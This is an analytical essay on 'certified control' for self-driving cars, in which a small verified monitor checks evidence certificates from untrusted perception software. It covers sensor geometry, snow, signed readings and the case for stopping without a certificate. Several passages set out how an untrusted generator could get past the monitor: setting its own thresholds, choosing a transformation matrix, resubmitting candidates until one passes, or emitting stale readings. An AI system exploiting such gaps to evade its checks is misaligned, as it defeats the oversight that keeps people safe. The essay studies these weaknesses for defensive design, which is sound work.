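In their 2020 draft, Jackson and colleagues give an example setting for w that rules out obstacles at least 3.5 cm wide at 3.7 metres. At 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 mph, it rules out only those at least 90 cm wide. They call the setting fairly conservative and say it would establish the absence of a car but not of a motorcycle.

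Both figures correspond to the same angle, a little over half a degree, because width divided by distance is about 0.94 cm per metre in each case. The limit at any other distance is 0.94 cm multiplied by the distance in metres. At 53 metres it is 0.94 × 53, or about 50 cm, roughly the width of an adult's shoulders.

The table applies this to the typical stopping distances in the UK's Highway Code, as listed by Driving Theory 4 All. The last column concerns height. Velodyne Lidar's *Puck* (2019), the datasheet for the model car's sensor, lists 16 rows spaced 2 degrees apart, so the gap between rows grows by about 3.5 cm per metre of distance.

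| Speed | Stopping distance | Narrowest obstacle ruled out | Vertical gap between sensor rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 12 m | 11 cm | 0.4 m |
| 30 mph | 23 m | 22 cm | 0.8 m |
| 40 mph | 36 m | 34 cm | 1.3 m |
| 50 mph | 53 m | 50 cm | 1.9 m |
| 60 mph | 73 m | 69 cm | 2.5 m |
| 70 mph | 96 m | 90 cm | 3.4 m |

Doubling the speed from 30 to 60 mph roughly triples the limit, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. (The Highway Code's distances allow for a human driver's reaction time, which accounts for 21 of the 96 metres at 70 mph. A computer could presumably react faster, so its limits would be somewhat better than these.)

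The last column shows that "rules out a car" is true of the car's width but not its height, at least with this sensor. At 96 metres the rows are 3.4 metres apart, and an ordinary car is about 1.5 metres tall. If the sensor is 1.7 metres above a flat road, its two middle rows point one degree above and one degree below the horizontal, so at 96 metres one is level with the road surface and the other is 3.4 metres up. The whole car fits between them. The draft's vertical check would not detect this gap, because it requires points only from scan rows that fall within the lane.

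According to a footnote in the draft, a full implementation should require denser points at higher speeds. The sensor allows for some tightening horizontally. With 25,000 points over 16 rows, each row has a reading about every quarter of a degree, or every 40 cm at 96 metres, so a stricter w could exclude most motorcycles as far as width goes. The spacing between rows allows no such tightening vertically. At 70 mph, a designer would have to set the 2021 monitor's explicit vertical limit, h, to at least 3.4 metres, or the car could never get a certificate. In the notation used earlier, a strict h empties C at that speed, while a loose h shrinks V. Avoiding this choice requires a sensor with more closely spaced rows.

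### Confetti and cables

Jackson and colleagues tried the certificate on their model car in two tests. In one, confetti stood in for snow. The generator removed the points that had few neighbours, which its filter classifies as snow, and built a certificate from the rest. The monitor accepted the certificate when the car was far enough from any obstacle ahead.

The other test used a generator sabotaged so that its filter also discarded thin but significant obstacles. Plastic cables represented fallen branches. Because the points on the cables were missing, the sideways density check failed and the monitor rejected the certificate.

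By the 2021 paper's definitions, the confetti test shows tolerance, because a safe action is accepted despite the confetti, and the cable test shows sensitivity, because an unsafe action is blocked. The paper swaps the two labels. Richmond's thesis, which uses the older terms, labels the tests correctly.

The tests show that the design can work but give little idea of how often it would, since Jackson and colleagues report neither the number of trials nor an error rate. Wang (2020), in *Testing certified control for LIDAR and vision perception*, a thesis on the physical and simulated tests, describes them as successful demonstrations "in simple scenarios". The cable test is the more informative of the two because it shows the monitor catching a mistake that developers could easily make. Richmond admits that tuning a snow filter is tricky. If the filter removes too little, the generator may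 include a flake, and the distance check fails. If it removes too much, it leaves holes, and the density check fails unless the holes are small. Most tuning errors therefore cause needless refusals rather than collisions. The exception is a hazard that looks like snow and leaves only small holes when filtered out, such as Richmond's example of a shower of small stones.

### From scattered flakes to a white-out

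Scattered snowflakes leave holes small enough to pass the density check, but in a white-out the holes merge and become too large to pass. The generator can't fill them with echoes from the flakes, because those echoes are too close to pass the distance check.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of where the change comes. The sensor takes a reading about every 0.23 degrees, and the draft's example setting permits a gap of 0.54 degrees. Losing one reading leaves a gap of 0.46 degrees, which passes. Losing two neighbours leaves 0.69 degrees, which fails. A certificate of 70 points uses about every second reading, so it depends on some 150 readings. If each reading has the same independent chance of hitting a flake, the chance that no two neighbours are lost is:

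- about 98% when flakes block 1% of readings
- about 70% when they block 5%
- less than 1% when they block 20%

The density setting therefore creates a fairly sharp limit for snow. The effect of real snow is probably worse than in this model, because a flake close to the sensor can block several neighbouring readings at once.

Even at 98%, refusals would be frequent. The sensor scans about 20 times a second and the monitor judges each certificate separately, so a failure rate of 1.5% would mean a refusal about every three seconds. Jackson and colleagues suggest accepting sparse patches as long as they don't recur systematically in later scans. This relies on snowflakes moving between scans while a stopped lorry stays in place. Waiting for later scans adds delay, and a car at 70 mph travels about 1.6 metres between scans.

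Open roads and ordinary traffic, as well as snow, can prevent a certificate. Every point must be an echo from beyond the stopping distance, so something there has to reflect the pulse. On an open road, pulses that clear the road surface may never come back. At 70 mph the stopping distance is 96 metres and the Puck's range is 100, so the reflecting object would have to be in the last four metres of that range. A car 50 metres ahead at the same speed is no immediate danger, but it is inside the stopping distance, and the check doesn't account for its motion. Read literally, the 2021 certificate's checks would fail in most motorway driving.

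The same group addressed both problems in a later design, described in *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars* (Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues, 2021) and tested only in simulation. The design divides the view ahead into a grid and requires at least one point in every cell. Open sky and anything beyond the sensor's range count as points at infinite distance. The generator also groups the points into objects and gives each object a velocity, so the monitor can calculate a separate stopping distance for each. In one test scenario the car followed another moving car, and in another, modelled on the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, a bicycle crossed the road.

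These changes enlarge C considerably, but they also add assumptions. A point at infinite distance records that no echo returned, which can happen with open sky or with a surface that reflects very little light, so it is weaker evidence than an echo from a distant wall. The velocities also need further evidence, since an ordinary LiDAR echo gives only a position. Guajardo and colleagues state that their checks don't yet handle sensor noise or missing points, both of which snow produces. The grid also affects how large an undetected obstacle can be. Points in neighbouring cells may lie at the far edges of their cells, leaving a gap of nearly two cell widths, so the check excludes only obstacles at least two cells wide and two cells tall.

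### Who sets the thresholds

The 2021 paper lists w, h, s and the stopping distance among the parameters "comprising" the certificate, and the verified program receives them as inputs along with the points. If the generator, which assembles the certificate, also set those values, it could widen its own envelope whenever it had trouble getting a certificate accepted.

If a programmer accidentally confused units and the generator sent w as 3.5 metres instead of 3.5 cm, three points per row would be enough to cross a 3.7-metre lane, and a car could fit undetected between two of them. The monitor would accept the certificate, and the proof would still hold, because the certificate does exclude every obstacle wider than 3.5 metres. Verification can't detect the mistake because the theorem holds for whatever thresholds the program receives.

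Jackson and colleagues surely didn't intend this. Their text calls the permitted gaps "constants", and on the model car the monitor itself contained the required distance, the size of the lane and the permitted gap. The project's web page, MIT CSAIL's *An Interlock for Self Driving Cars*, likewise says that the designer chooses the checks and the level of safety long before the car is on the road. But the printed interface doesn't settle the question, and a production team could easily build it the wrong way.

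The stopping distance can't be a constant because it changes with speed. The 2019 workshop paper shows how the monitor can calculate it without relying on the generator. The monitor stores an assumed maximum deceleration and receives a signed speed reading from a unit that counts wheel rotations. With speed v and deceleration a, the braking distance is v²/(2a). At a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, that is 10 metres at a speed of 10 metres per second and 40 metres at 20 metres per second. The generator can't reduce the calculated distance, but the actual distance can be longer on ice, where the car may not reach the assumed deceleration.

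The edges of the lane are harder because they move relative to the car on every bend and only perception can find them, so the generator has to supply them. A generator that reported a lane 50 cm wide would need to show only that a 50 cm strip was clear. A monitor with a minimum width would reject that lane, but it could still accept a lane of the right width in the wrong place, so the lane needs its own certificate. In Jackson and colleagues' version of that certificate, the generator supplies some of the brightness thresholds that the monitor uses to pick out lane markings in the camera image. The draft suggests adjusting these thresholds during driving so that faded lines can pass. That might be reasonable, since the monitor keeps a fixed threshold for how well the proposed line must match the image. But the generator still has some control over its own test, so a safety case would have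 to show that no choice of brightness threshold can make the monitor accept a shadow as a lane line.

Putting the thresholds in the monitor determines who controls them, but a designer still has to choose their values, which requires knowing how many needless refusals each increase in strictness adds. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2023) measures this kind of trade-off for a different task. Its generator is a neural network that finds railway signs in camera images, and its monitor checks that each detected sign contains two shapes of similar size at the right angle, within fixed tolerances. On 28,283 artificially generated images, the monitor rejected 4,595 of the smallest network's 4,597 false detections, along with 3,800 of its 25,514 correct ones. The monitor would have caught one of the few errors it missed if the angle tolerance had been 8 degrees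 instead of 18, but a stricter tolerance would also reject more genuine signs.

Roßbach and Leuschel leave obstacle detection with LiDAR to future work, and Jackson and colleagues report no comparable counts for w and h. A developer who wanted to halve w to protect motorcyclists could work out the safety gain from the geometry, but would have to drive through real snow to find out how often the car would brake unnecessarily.

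## The argument that a missing certificate should stop the car

When no acceptable certificate arrives, a car with certified control brakes or takes some other fallback. Jackson and colleagues never set out the argument for this in one place, but their papers contain the parts of it:

1. An accepted certificate implies the safety property while its assumptions hold.
2. The evidence is positive: the presence of readings supports the claim, and their absence never does.
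3. Silence counts as refusal.
4. Outside the envelope the designers considered, the generator will probably fail to produce a valid certificate.
5. Intervening is then safer than continuing.

Premise 1 applies only to accepted certificates, not missing ones. A refusal means that driving on has not been proved safe, which doesn't prove that it is dangerous, so the case for stopping always needs premise 5. Premise 4 supports the more ambitious claim that the car will stop in conditions nobody planned for.

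### What acceptance is worth

For the LiDAR certificate, premise 1 is fairly well supported. Once the monitor rejects empty certificates and the height limit is right, "no large solid obstacle" follows geometrically from closely spaced distant points. Jackson and colleagues argue that limitations such as the thin pole weaken the safety property without affecting its credibility. That is fair, because the monitor does establish the property as stated, even if a passenger would want a stronger one.

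Camera certificates are weaker because a single pixel, unlike a LiDAR point, shows nothing about the surroundings without further context. Jackson and colleagues call their lane certificate "inherently less trustworthy" for the related reason that lane lines are a social convention rather than a physical obstacle. They also designed a combined certificate, in which the monitor uses LiDAR points to check that the supposed lane lines lie on the ground. But the generator works out where the ground is and supplies no evidence for it, so the ground-finding software is back in the trusted base. Premise 1 then holds only if unverified software has worked, which is the kind of assumption certified control was meant to avoid.

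### Positive evidence

Automatic emergency braking, by contrast, acts when it detects an obstacle and otherwise lets the car carry on, so if the software discards the echo from a pedestrian, the result looks the same as a clear road. Under premise 2, discarding the echoes from a large obstacle only leaves a hole, as in the mailbox example.

Guajardo and colleagues made this an explicit rule in their certified perception design, presented at a workshop in May 2021. They wanted to guard against perception errors, and cite a study by Boggs and colleagues of nearly 160,000 disengagements, when a test car's automation hands over control or a person takes it. Perception errors directly caused 21% of them, and Guajardo and colleagues consider perception an indirect cause of another 53%.

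Along with each object's set of LiDAR points and its velocity, the generator supplies a label that shows whether the set is part of the ground and a list of point pairs that link the set together. The monitor then applies five tests:

- Contiguity: the two points in each pair are no more than a fixed distance apart.
- Velocity: the points in each pair move at close to the velocity of the whole set.
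- Density: every cell of a grid covering the view ahead contains at least one point.
- Ground height: every point in a set labelled as ground is at ground level.
- Collision distance: no point in a set is within the stopping distance, which the monitor calculates from the set's velocity, the car's velocity and assumed maximum decelerations.

The collision test is the one that prevents a crash, but it relies on the other four. Suppose the generator merges a stationary cyclist with a lorry that is pulling away, and gives both the lorry's velocity. The car would seem to need less room to stop. The contiguity and velocity tests are meant to catch this mistake. The road just in front of the car is always within the stopping distance, so the collision test presumably skips anything labelled as ground. Without the ground-height test, it could therefore skip a pedestrian whom the generator had labelled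 as road. The density test stops the generator from leaving the pedestrian out.

Open sky complicates the density test because pulses aimed at it never return. If the monitor treated every empty cell as sky, a generator could again hide an obstacle by omitting its points, so the design requires explicit points at infinite distance. This works only if the sensor signs a record of each pulse that fails to return, since otherwise the generator could label any direction as sky. Even then, the design follows premise 2 more in form than in substance, because the record it requires is of an absence. A stricter monitor could accept such records only above the horizon, but it would refuse more often on long, open roads.

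Guajardo and colleagues tried the design in four scenarios in CARLA, a driving simulator. In the Tempe scenario, with a bicycle crossing the road, the generator sorted the scene into objects correctly. The monitor calculated that the bicycle was too close for the car's speed, so the certificate failed the collision test, which would trigger emergency braking. This is useful evidence that the collision test can handle a moving obstacle, but it is little evidence of how the design handles perception errors, because the generator didn't make any. The scenario in which the car came up behind two vehicles too close together for the generator to separate is a better test of those errors, but Guajardo and colleagues don't give its outcome.

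Guajardo and colleagues describe two weaknesses in the tests. The tests can't detect that the generator has split one object into several, though this seems less dangerous than merging objects, since every piece must still pass the collision test. The tests can also reject a good certificate when the sensor views a surface almost edge-on. For example, a wall might run parallel to the road, two metres to one side of the sensor. Sixty metres ahead, two neighbouring pulses 0.23 degrees apart would hit it about eight metres apart, too far for a reasonable contiguity limit. (Guajardo and colleagues call this a failure of the density check, but their description fits the contiguity test better.) The readings don't show whether the wall is continuous between the two points, so a rule that requires positive evidence must reject the certificate.

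### Stale evidence and silence

Genuine readings can still mislead if they are old. Jackson and colleagues built a defence against this for camera images and tested it on a computer, with a simulated sensor that picked dashcam images at random. The sensor added a timestamp to each image and signed the result with a private key. The monitor held the matching public key, so it could detect any alteration. It accepted an image only if the image was newer than all previous ones and no more than 0.8 seconds old, then checked the proposed lane lines. It sent a "stop" command to the actuators if any check failed or if it received no certificate for 0.8 seconds.

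Jackson and colleagues then wrote four malicious generators. One proposed false lane lines, which failed the lane checks. Another altered the image or its timestamp, so the signature no longer matched. The third sent stale images, which failed the age limit, and the last sent nothing, so the timeout expired. The monitor caught all four. These were simple attacks by the people who had designed the defence, so they show that the mechanism works but not that it is hard to defeat. For safety, though, accidents matter more than attacks. A crashed program, an overloaded processor and a loose cable can all stop certificates from arriving, and the monitor doesn't need to identify the cause.

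The two time limits add up. If the monitor accepts an image that is already 0.8 seconds old and the generator then crashes, the monitor waits another 0.8 seconds before it sends "stop". Its latest evidence is then 1.6 seconds old. A car at 70 mph travels 50 metres in that time, and the stopping distance has to include those 50 metres. Checking a lane certificate took another 0.18 seconds on average on a laptop, which Jackson and colleagues accept is too slow for a production car.

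LiDAR could have much tighter limits, since the sensor on the model car completes a scan every 50 milliseconds. Richmond timed four ways of signing and verifying 100 points. The quickest, which combines each point with a secret that the sensor and monitor share, took 1.4 milliseconds. Ed25519, a modern public-key scheme, took 18 milliseconds. Two older public-key schemes took more than half a second, too slow to keep up with the scans. Richmond ran these tests in simulation, and the points on the model car were unsigned.

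Richmond also suggests that the age limit can be fairly loose because a car's surroundings don't usually change very quickly. That seems too relaxed when each point has its own timestamp. With a limit of 0.8 seconds, a generator could combine points from 16 scans. A pedestrian crossing the lane moves about a metre in that time, which is more than the width of a person, so every direction the pedestrian blocks in one scan is clear in another. A bug that mixed up stored scans could therefore produce a certificate made entirely of genuine, recent readings that don't show the pedestrian. The monitor can prevent this by requiring all the points to come from one scan.

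Jackson and colleagues also mention a variant in which the monitor has its own sensor. The generator only specifies where to look, and the monitor takes the readings itself. This would avoid most of the problems with signatures and old data, but it would require another sensor.

The actuators also have to treat silence as a refusal. A crashed monitor can't send a "stop" command, so they need a timeout of their own. No signature protects against interference that makes the sensor itself give false readings. Richmond gives the example of someone placing reflective surfaces on the road to scatter the laser pulses.

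### A trigger without a list of dangers

The main attraction of using a missing certificate as the trigger is that it can stop the car in conditions the designers didn't foresee. They specify the proof the car needs, and anything that prevents that proof stops the car. The LiDAR monitor's single density check, for example, responds whenever there are too few distant echoes. Snow, fog, spray from lorries, dust and mud on the sensor can all cause this, and so can a swarm of insects or a failing laser that nobody thought of. Building a separate detector for each dangerous condition is a more obvious approach, but each detector needs its own testing and the list of conditions is never complete.

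The designers still need a list, but of claims to prove instead of dangers to detect. This list is much shorter, though they can still leave something out. For example, the LiDAR certificate doesn't cover grip, so black ice doesn't invalidate it.

Recordings of real driving give some support to premise 4. Jackson and colleagues ran their lane certificate on recordings from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The certificate assumes that the lane lines are at least partly visible. In some recordings, cars queuing at a traffic light hid the lines, and in another a line had faded badly. The certificates failed in these cases, although nobody had programmed the monitor to recognise queues or worn paint. Jackson and colleagues list these as failures of the design, but they are also examples of the trigger responding to a broken assumption, as premise 4 predicts.

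### From "likely" to a guarantee

A few examples don't establish how often this happens, and Jackson and colleagues claim only that a refusal outside the envelope is "likely". The claim comes from a comparison with other research, not from their proof or results, and their 2020 draft used the same wording.

Frequent checking makes up for a weak "likely" only if the results are at least partly independent. Suppose that outside the envelope each certificate has only a 10% chance of refusal. With 20 certificates a second and fully independent results, the chance of at least one refusal would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, within one second and 99.8% within three. In falling snow the results are partly independent, because the flakes move between scans. On black ice, the monitor accepts the first certificate and the next thousand because ice doesn't affect the readings.

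A guarantee would have to take roughly this form, where K is the designers' envelope:

For every situation outside K, no selection of the genuine readings available in that situation passes the monitor's checks.

The words "no selection" cover every possible generator, including a malicious one, so the proof would concern only the sensors and the monitor. But the designers would first have to write K down, since "considered by the designers" doesn't define a set.

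The difficulty of the proof then depends on what K contains. A top speed of 40 mph is easy to handle, because the monitor can read a signed speed measurement and reject anything higher. A limit on fog is harder, because the designers would need to show that fog beyond the limit always removes enough echoes to fail the density check, even with the best sensor the car might carry. If a condition leaves every signed reading unchanged, no proof is possible until the designers add a sensor that responds to it.

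*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for testing and verifying systems that use machine learning, lists similar questions to settle before a monitor can enforce a formal property, including which variables the monitor can observe, how much history it must keep, how it represents uncertainty, and under what conditions it can soundly detect a violation. The agenda also acknowledges that a formal model can't supply every threshold and that some have to come from testing, so even a formal guarantee about fog would depend partly on measurements of fog.

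### Refusals caused by bugs

The chief objection to the scheme is that a bug in the certificate generator can prevent a certificate, making the car brake even though its proposed action was safe. A conventional monitor that does its own perception doesn't depend on the main software in this way. Jackson and colleagues raise this objection themselves in the 2021 paper.

Jackson and colleagues reply that it seems reasonable to stop a car whose code has failed. Programmers of critical systems already do something similar with runtime assertions, which are statements in the code that must be true whenever the program reaches them. If an assertion is false, the program stops, on the principle that a program in an unexpected state shouldn't carry on. The reply is strongest when the certificate is a by-product of the software's ordinary analysis of the road, as they intend. If the software can't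 find 70 good LiDAR points on a clear road, it may well have lost track of the road too.

Ariane 5, an example used to support this argument, counts against it. The rocket's guidance unit used software from Ariane 4, including a routine that served no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. This made one of the routine's results too large to store as a 16-bit number, which caused an error. The specification required the processor to shut down after any error, and the backup unit, which ran the same software, had already shut down for the same reason. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles, and the rocket broke up.

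Jackson and colleagues leave open whether the shutdown caused the loss, but the Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) is fairly clear that it did. The Board concluded that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal" and described both units as still healthy. It recommended that sensors never stop sending their best estimates. Premise 4 held in this case, since the rocket left the envelope that its software's designers had considered, an automatic check detected this, and the system intervened, but premise 5 failed because the intervention was what proved fatal.

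A car, unlike a rocket, can usually stop, so the Ariane 5 case doesn't refute certified control. The Board also thought that engineers should assume software is faulty until they have shown it to be correct, which fits well with keeping the generator out of the trusted base. But the case does show that "the code has failed, so stop" isn't a safe rule by itself. Jackson and colleagues concede this when they write that needless refusals become "more problematic when safety interventions are themselves risky".

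A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. Let p be the share of refusals in which the proposed action really was unsafe, H the average harm from carrying on in those cases, and I the average harm from intervening. If intervening prevents the harm, and carrying on is otherwise harmless, a policy of always stopping is right when

p × H > I

Suppose the generator proposes an unsafe action once in a million certificates and the monitor catches it, while bugs and sparse readings cause a needless refusal once in ten thousand. Then only about 1% of refusals are justified, and stopping makes sense only if an intervention does less than a hundredth of the harm of an unsafe action. That may be true of gentle braking on an empty street, but it is less obviously true of an emergency stop on a motorway.

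Improving the driving software can make p smaller, because a better generator gives the monitor fewer real mistakes to catch. The railway-sign experiment by Roßbach and Leuschel shows this effect. They put three neural networks behind the same monitor, and their counts give these shares:

| Network | False signs among its detections | Correct detections among those refused |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized | 12% | 53% |
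| Smallest | 15% | 45% |
| Largest | 21% | 28% |

Networks that made fewer mistakes had a larger share of needless refusals. These refusals came from the monitor's checks rather than from bugs, and the images were artificial, but the same arithmetic applies to a car. If a generator hardly ever proposes anything unsafe, nearly all its refusals will happen on safe roads.

When the car brakes for no reason, it leaves a record that developers can use to look for the bug, which counts in favour of the design. If the monitor let the car continue whenever it detected a possible software fault, the same bug could hide a real obstacle. So the objection is mainly a reason to test the generator thoroughly and make interventions gentle. Until developers have done both, though, premise 5 is the weakest of the five.

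### End-to-end driving

Jackson and colleagues also assume that a logical safety case can justify the design of the main driving software, and they call this assumption their "most fundamental." They think it would have been uncontroversial before recent advances in machine learning, since designers should be able to explain why their system works. End-to-end learning challenges this assumption because a single neural network turns sensor data into steering commands, with no separate stages for an engineer to explain.

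End-to-end driving was mostly a research topic in 2021. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are now developing end-to-end systems, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Tesla said it abandoned its older code because "codifying human values was really difficult", as quoted in *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, from the newsletter Understanding AI. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the research, finds that the public evidence for these systems' safety still consists mainly of benchmark results rather than deployable safety certificates.

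Certified control doesn't require an assumption this strong. The monitor checks whether an action is safe, regardless of how the software chose it. An end-to-end network could propose a path, and a separate program could then search the LiDAR data for points showing that the path is clear. The survey makes a similar point more generally, that developers can add runtime safety mechanisms without giving up end-to-end learning.

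But the separate program weakens the reply to the objection about bugs. The driving software's own analysis no longer produces the certificate, so a missing certificate may mean only that the certificate program has a bug, while the network is driving well. The monitor would also reject some good driving that nobody can reduce to a simple check. For example, a network might learn to edge into a busy junction because other drivers usually make room. If engineers couldn't express that judgement as a driving rule, they will probably struggle to express it as a certificate.

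Some newer driving models, such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super, do produce a written account of their reasoning along with each planned path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes a monitor that checks whether a model's path matches its own description of the manoeuvre. This can catch a model that describes slowing down and then plans to accelerate. But if the model has missed a cyclist, the description and the path may agree and both be wrong. A certificate needs evidence that the generator can't make up, such as signed sensor readings. A written explanation doesn't qualify, because it comes from the same network as the path it explains.

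Companies have compromised by adding a separate safety system to the main driving model. NVIDIA pairs an end-to-end system with a parallel "classical safety stack" in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) rejects purely end-to-end driving as a black box and describes a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company's main model keeps explicit representations of objects and roads to make such checks possible.

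Like certified control, Waymo's layer requires the car to pass a check before it acts. But the layer is based on AI, so it is not a small program that a person could verify by hand. It may also be less independent than Waymo suggests, because the part of the main model that generates the paths also produces signals for validating them. If the main model fails to perceive an obstacle, the check might miss it too. Jackson and colleagues' monitor is less exposed to this problem because it requires readings from beyond where the obstacle would be, but it can approve only driving that such readings justify.

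## Certificates that are accepted when their assumptions are false

The main threat to the argument for certified control is silent failure, where the monitor accepts a certificate whose assumptions are false and the car keeps driving normally.

### Perfect readings on ice

Suppose a car is travelling at 70 mph on a clear night, on a level road covered in black ice. The LiDAR points are dense and distant, so they pass every check. The monitor requires them to lie beyond the stopping distance, which is set at the Highway Code's figure of 96 metres. About 75 metres of that is braking distance, which assumes a friction coefficient of roughly 0.67 between tyres and road.

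On ice the friction coefficient μ can be about 0.1. The braking distance from speed v is v²/(2μg), where g is gravitational acceleration, which is about 500 metres by this report's calculation. If a lorry has stopped just past the 96-metre mark, the car brakes as planned and hits it at about 65 mph.

The readings were accurate and the first 96 metres were clear, but the monitor compared the readings with the wrong distance. Jackson and colleagues had a similar problem with their model car, which couldn't measure its speed accurately. They solved it by assuming that the car was always at its maximum speed. The equivalent for friction would be to assume ice all year, but a car with a LiDAR range of only about 100 metres could then hardly ever get a certificate at 70 mph.

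More LiDAR points wouldn't help either. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit on any monitor that must make different decisions in two situations that look alike to it. Applied to ice, let α be the chance that the monitor approves 70 mph on the icy road, β the chance that it refuses 70 mph on a dry one, and δ a measure from 0 to 1 of how differently its readings behave on the two roads. Then

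α + β + δ ≥ 1

If the readings are the same on both roads, δ is 0, and a monitor that approves 99.9% of certificates on the dry road must approve at least 99.9% on the ice. The monitor can distinguish the roads only if ice changes one of its readings. LiDAR units also measure how strongly a surface reflects, which ice might affect, but the certificate doesn't use this. Even with a fairly good ice sensor, where δ is 0.9, the monitor's error rates on the two roads add up to at least 10%.

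### Parking arms and missing road

Obstacles that the checks miss are also silent failures, but they don't all have the same remedy. A thin upright pole returns a few echoes on each scan row, so a better generator could detect it and slow the car before the monitor has to intervene. A parking arm is harder to handle because, according to Jackson and colleagues' 2020 draft, a thin horizontal obstacle can fall between two scan rows and return no echo at all, which leaves both the generator and the monitor with no data on it. Slanted obstacles, such as a leaning pole, are more like the upright pole because they usually cross several rows.

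Missing road can make the evidence look better. If a bridge ahead has collapsed, pulses that would have hit the road hit something further away. The distance check sets a minimum but no maximum, so those points pass easily. The later design by Guajardo and colleagues should do better with a small pit. Points on the pit's far wall are too low to count as ground and too close to count as a safe obstacle, so the monitor should reject the certificate. But a wide gap over dark water might return no echoes, and that design treats a missing echo as open space.

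### Sunlight on a barrier

The LiDAR certificate also depends on knowing where the lane is. Jackson and colleagues' lane certificate contains a camera image, two curves describing the lane's edges as seen from above, a matrix that converts between that view and the camera's, and brightness thresholds. The monitor applies two tests.

The geometric test measures the perpendicular distance between the two curves. This distance must stay nearly constant along the lane, and its average must be close to the legal lane width, which is 12 feet (3.7 metres) on an American freeway.

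The image-matching test checks that the curves correspond to something in the picture:

1. The monitor keeps only the pixels that are brighter than a threshold or lie on a sharp edge.
2. It uses the matrix to convert the proposed lines to the camera's view.
3. It turns each line into a slightly blurred template, in which the part nearest the car counts most and bright pixels to either side reduce the score.
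4. It slides the template across the picture. The best match must lie on the proposed line and score above a fixed threshold.

Because of the penalty in step 3, a broad bright patch scores badly and a thin stripe scores well.

Jackson and colleagues replayed openpilot recordings through these tests, including some from ordinary streets and a rainy night. Each certificate took up about 45 KB, nearly all of it the image. The monitor caught openpilot misplacing the lane several times. Some of these errors were hard to spot in the camera image but much clearer from above. Openpilot corrected itself within a few seconds each time. In the model car tests, they laid extra strips of coloured tape to mislead a simple lane finder, and the monitor rejected every false line.

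The refusals for hidden and faded lines, described earlier, may be a nuisance, but they err on the side of safety. Jackson and colleagues suggest that self-driving cars might simply need better road markings.

Some cars, notably Teslas, have swerved towards concrete barriers, apparently because a band of sunlight looked like a lane line. Jackson and colleagues took one such image from an online video and confirmed that the lines in it failed the geometric test. They believe their tests would catch most such cases, but one image is very little evidence for that, and they accept that a false line could pass both tests.

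Some simple geometry shows how. The view from above treats every pixel as if it were on the road. If the camera is at height H, a bright band at height h and sideways distance y appears on the road at a distance of

yH / (H − h)

If a camera is 1.2 metres up and sunlight falls on a band 40 cm up a barrier 1.2 metres to the camera's right, the band appears to be a line on the road 1.8 metres to the right. When a car is in the middle of a standard lane, the line should be 1.85 metres to the right, and the band runs parallel to the road as a real line would. Both tests could therefore pass, and the car would seem to be in the middle of its lane even though the barrier is about 30 cm from its side. A LiDAR certificate for the same lane might fail because the barrier stands inside the supposed lane, but only if the barrier is tall enough to block the pulses.

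### Trying until something passes

The geometric test is weaker because the generator also supplies the matrix. A perspective matrix can move four points to almost any other four positions, so for nearly any two straight streaks in an image, some matrix makes them look parallel and 12 feet apart. Jackson and colleagues' first version had a fixed matrix in the monitor, which avoided this problem but coped less well with bends and changes in camera angle. Letting the generator choose the matrix made the certifiable set larger but the validity domain smaller. A sensible compromise might be to have the monitor accept only matrices that correspond to a small tilt of the camera from its measured position.

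A generator can exploit this freedom without being malicious. Wan and colleagues consider a generator that keeps proposing candidates until a check accepts one. If each bad candidate has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of k bad candidates passes is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40% for ten candidates and 92% for fifty. Different lines proposed for the same image wouldn't be independent, so the real increase would probably be smaller, but the car's error rate could still exceed the 5% rate for each candidate.

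Jackson and colleagues' monitor accepts only images newer than any it has already received, so the generator can submit only one candidate per image. It can still try many candidates by running a copy of the monitor's checks in advance and submitting only one that passes. Engineers who want fewer needless refusals would have good reason to build this. The LiDAR certificate is much less exposed to such a search because its proof covers every possible selection of genuine points, so searching among selections can't hide an obstacle that the proof rules out. No comparable proof exists for the lane certificate.

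### A lane line in the air

Jackson and colleagues combined the camera with LiDAR because of the sunlit barrier. The generator uses the known positions of the two sensors to convert points on the proposed lane lines into LiDAR directions, then adds the LiDAR readings in those directions to the certificate. The monitor checks that these readings lie close to the ground.

One test used a strip of tape on the floor and another on a raised platform, placed so that the pair looked like a proper lane in the camera image. The monitor rejected the certificate because the points on the right-hand line were above the ground. The test shows how a second sensor can expose a false assumption about the first, though it covered only one arrangement of tape.

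The generator's ground finder is in the trusted base because the certificate contains no evidence for its choice of ground. The ground finder uses random sample consensus (RANSAC), which repeatedly fits a plane to a few randomly chosen points and keeps the plane that fits the most points. It also limits the plane's slope and height.

If the ground finder wrongly chose a plane that touched the real line on the left and the bright band on the barrier to the right, both would count as lines on the ground. That plane would rise 40 cm over about 3 metres, a slope of about 13%, so a strict limit on sideways slope would exclude it. But Jackson and colleagues report that their ground finder already struggles with steep or very uneven roads, and a stricter limit would presumably make that worse.

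Moving the ground finder into the monitor would be hard because the algorithm is too complex to verify easily and the monitor receives only the points in the certificate, not the whole scan. Jackson and colleagues hope to have the generator prove its choice of ground, perhaps by including some low-lying points. This would probably help on an ordinary street, but next to a ditch the lowest points aren't on the road, so the proof would need its own assumption.

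### Following distance on a slippery hill

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules, makes more of its physical assumptions explicit. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to its logic, describes each rule as a condition paired with a "proper response". The condition, such as a minimum distance to the car in front, is one the car can check immediately. The response, such as braking, keeps the car safe if the condition held when the response began. The introduction states that no such rule can guarantee future safety without assumptions about how other vehicles behave.

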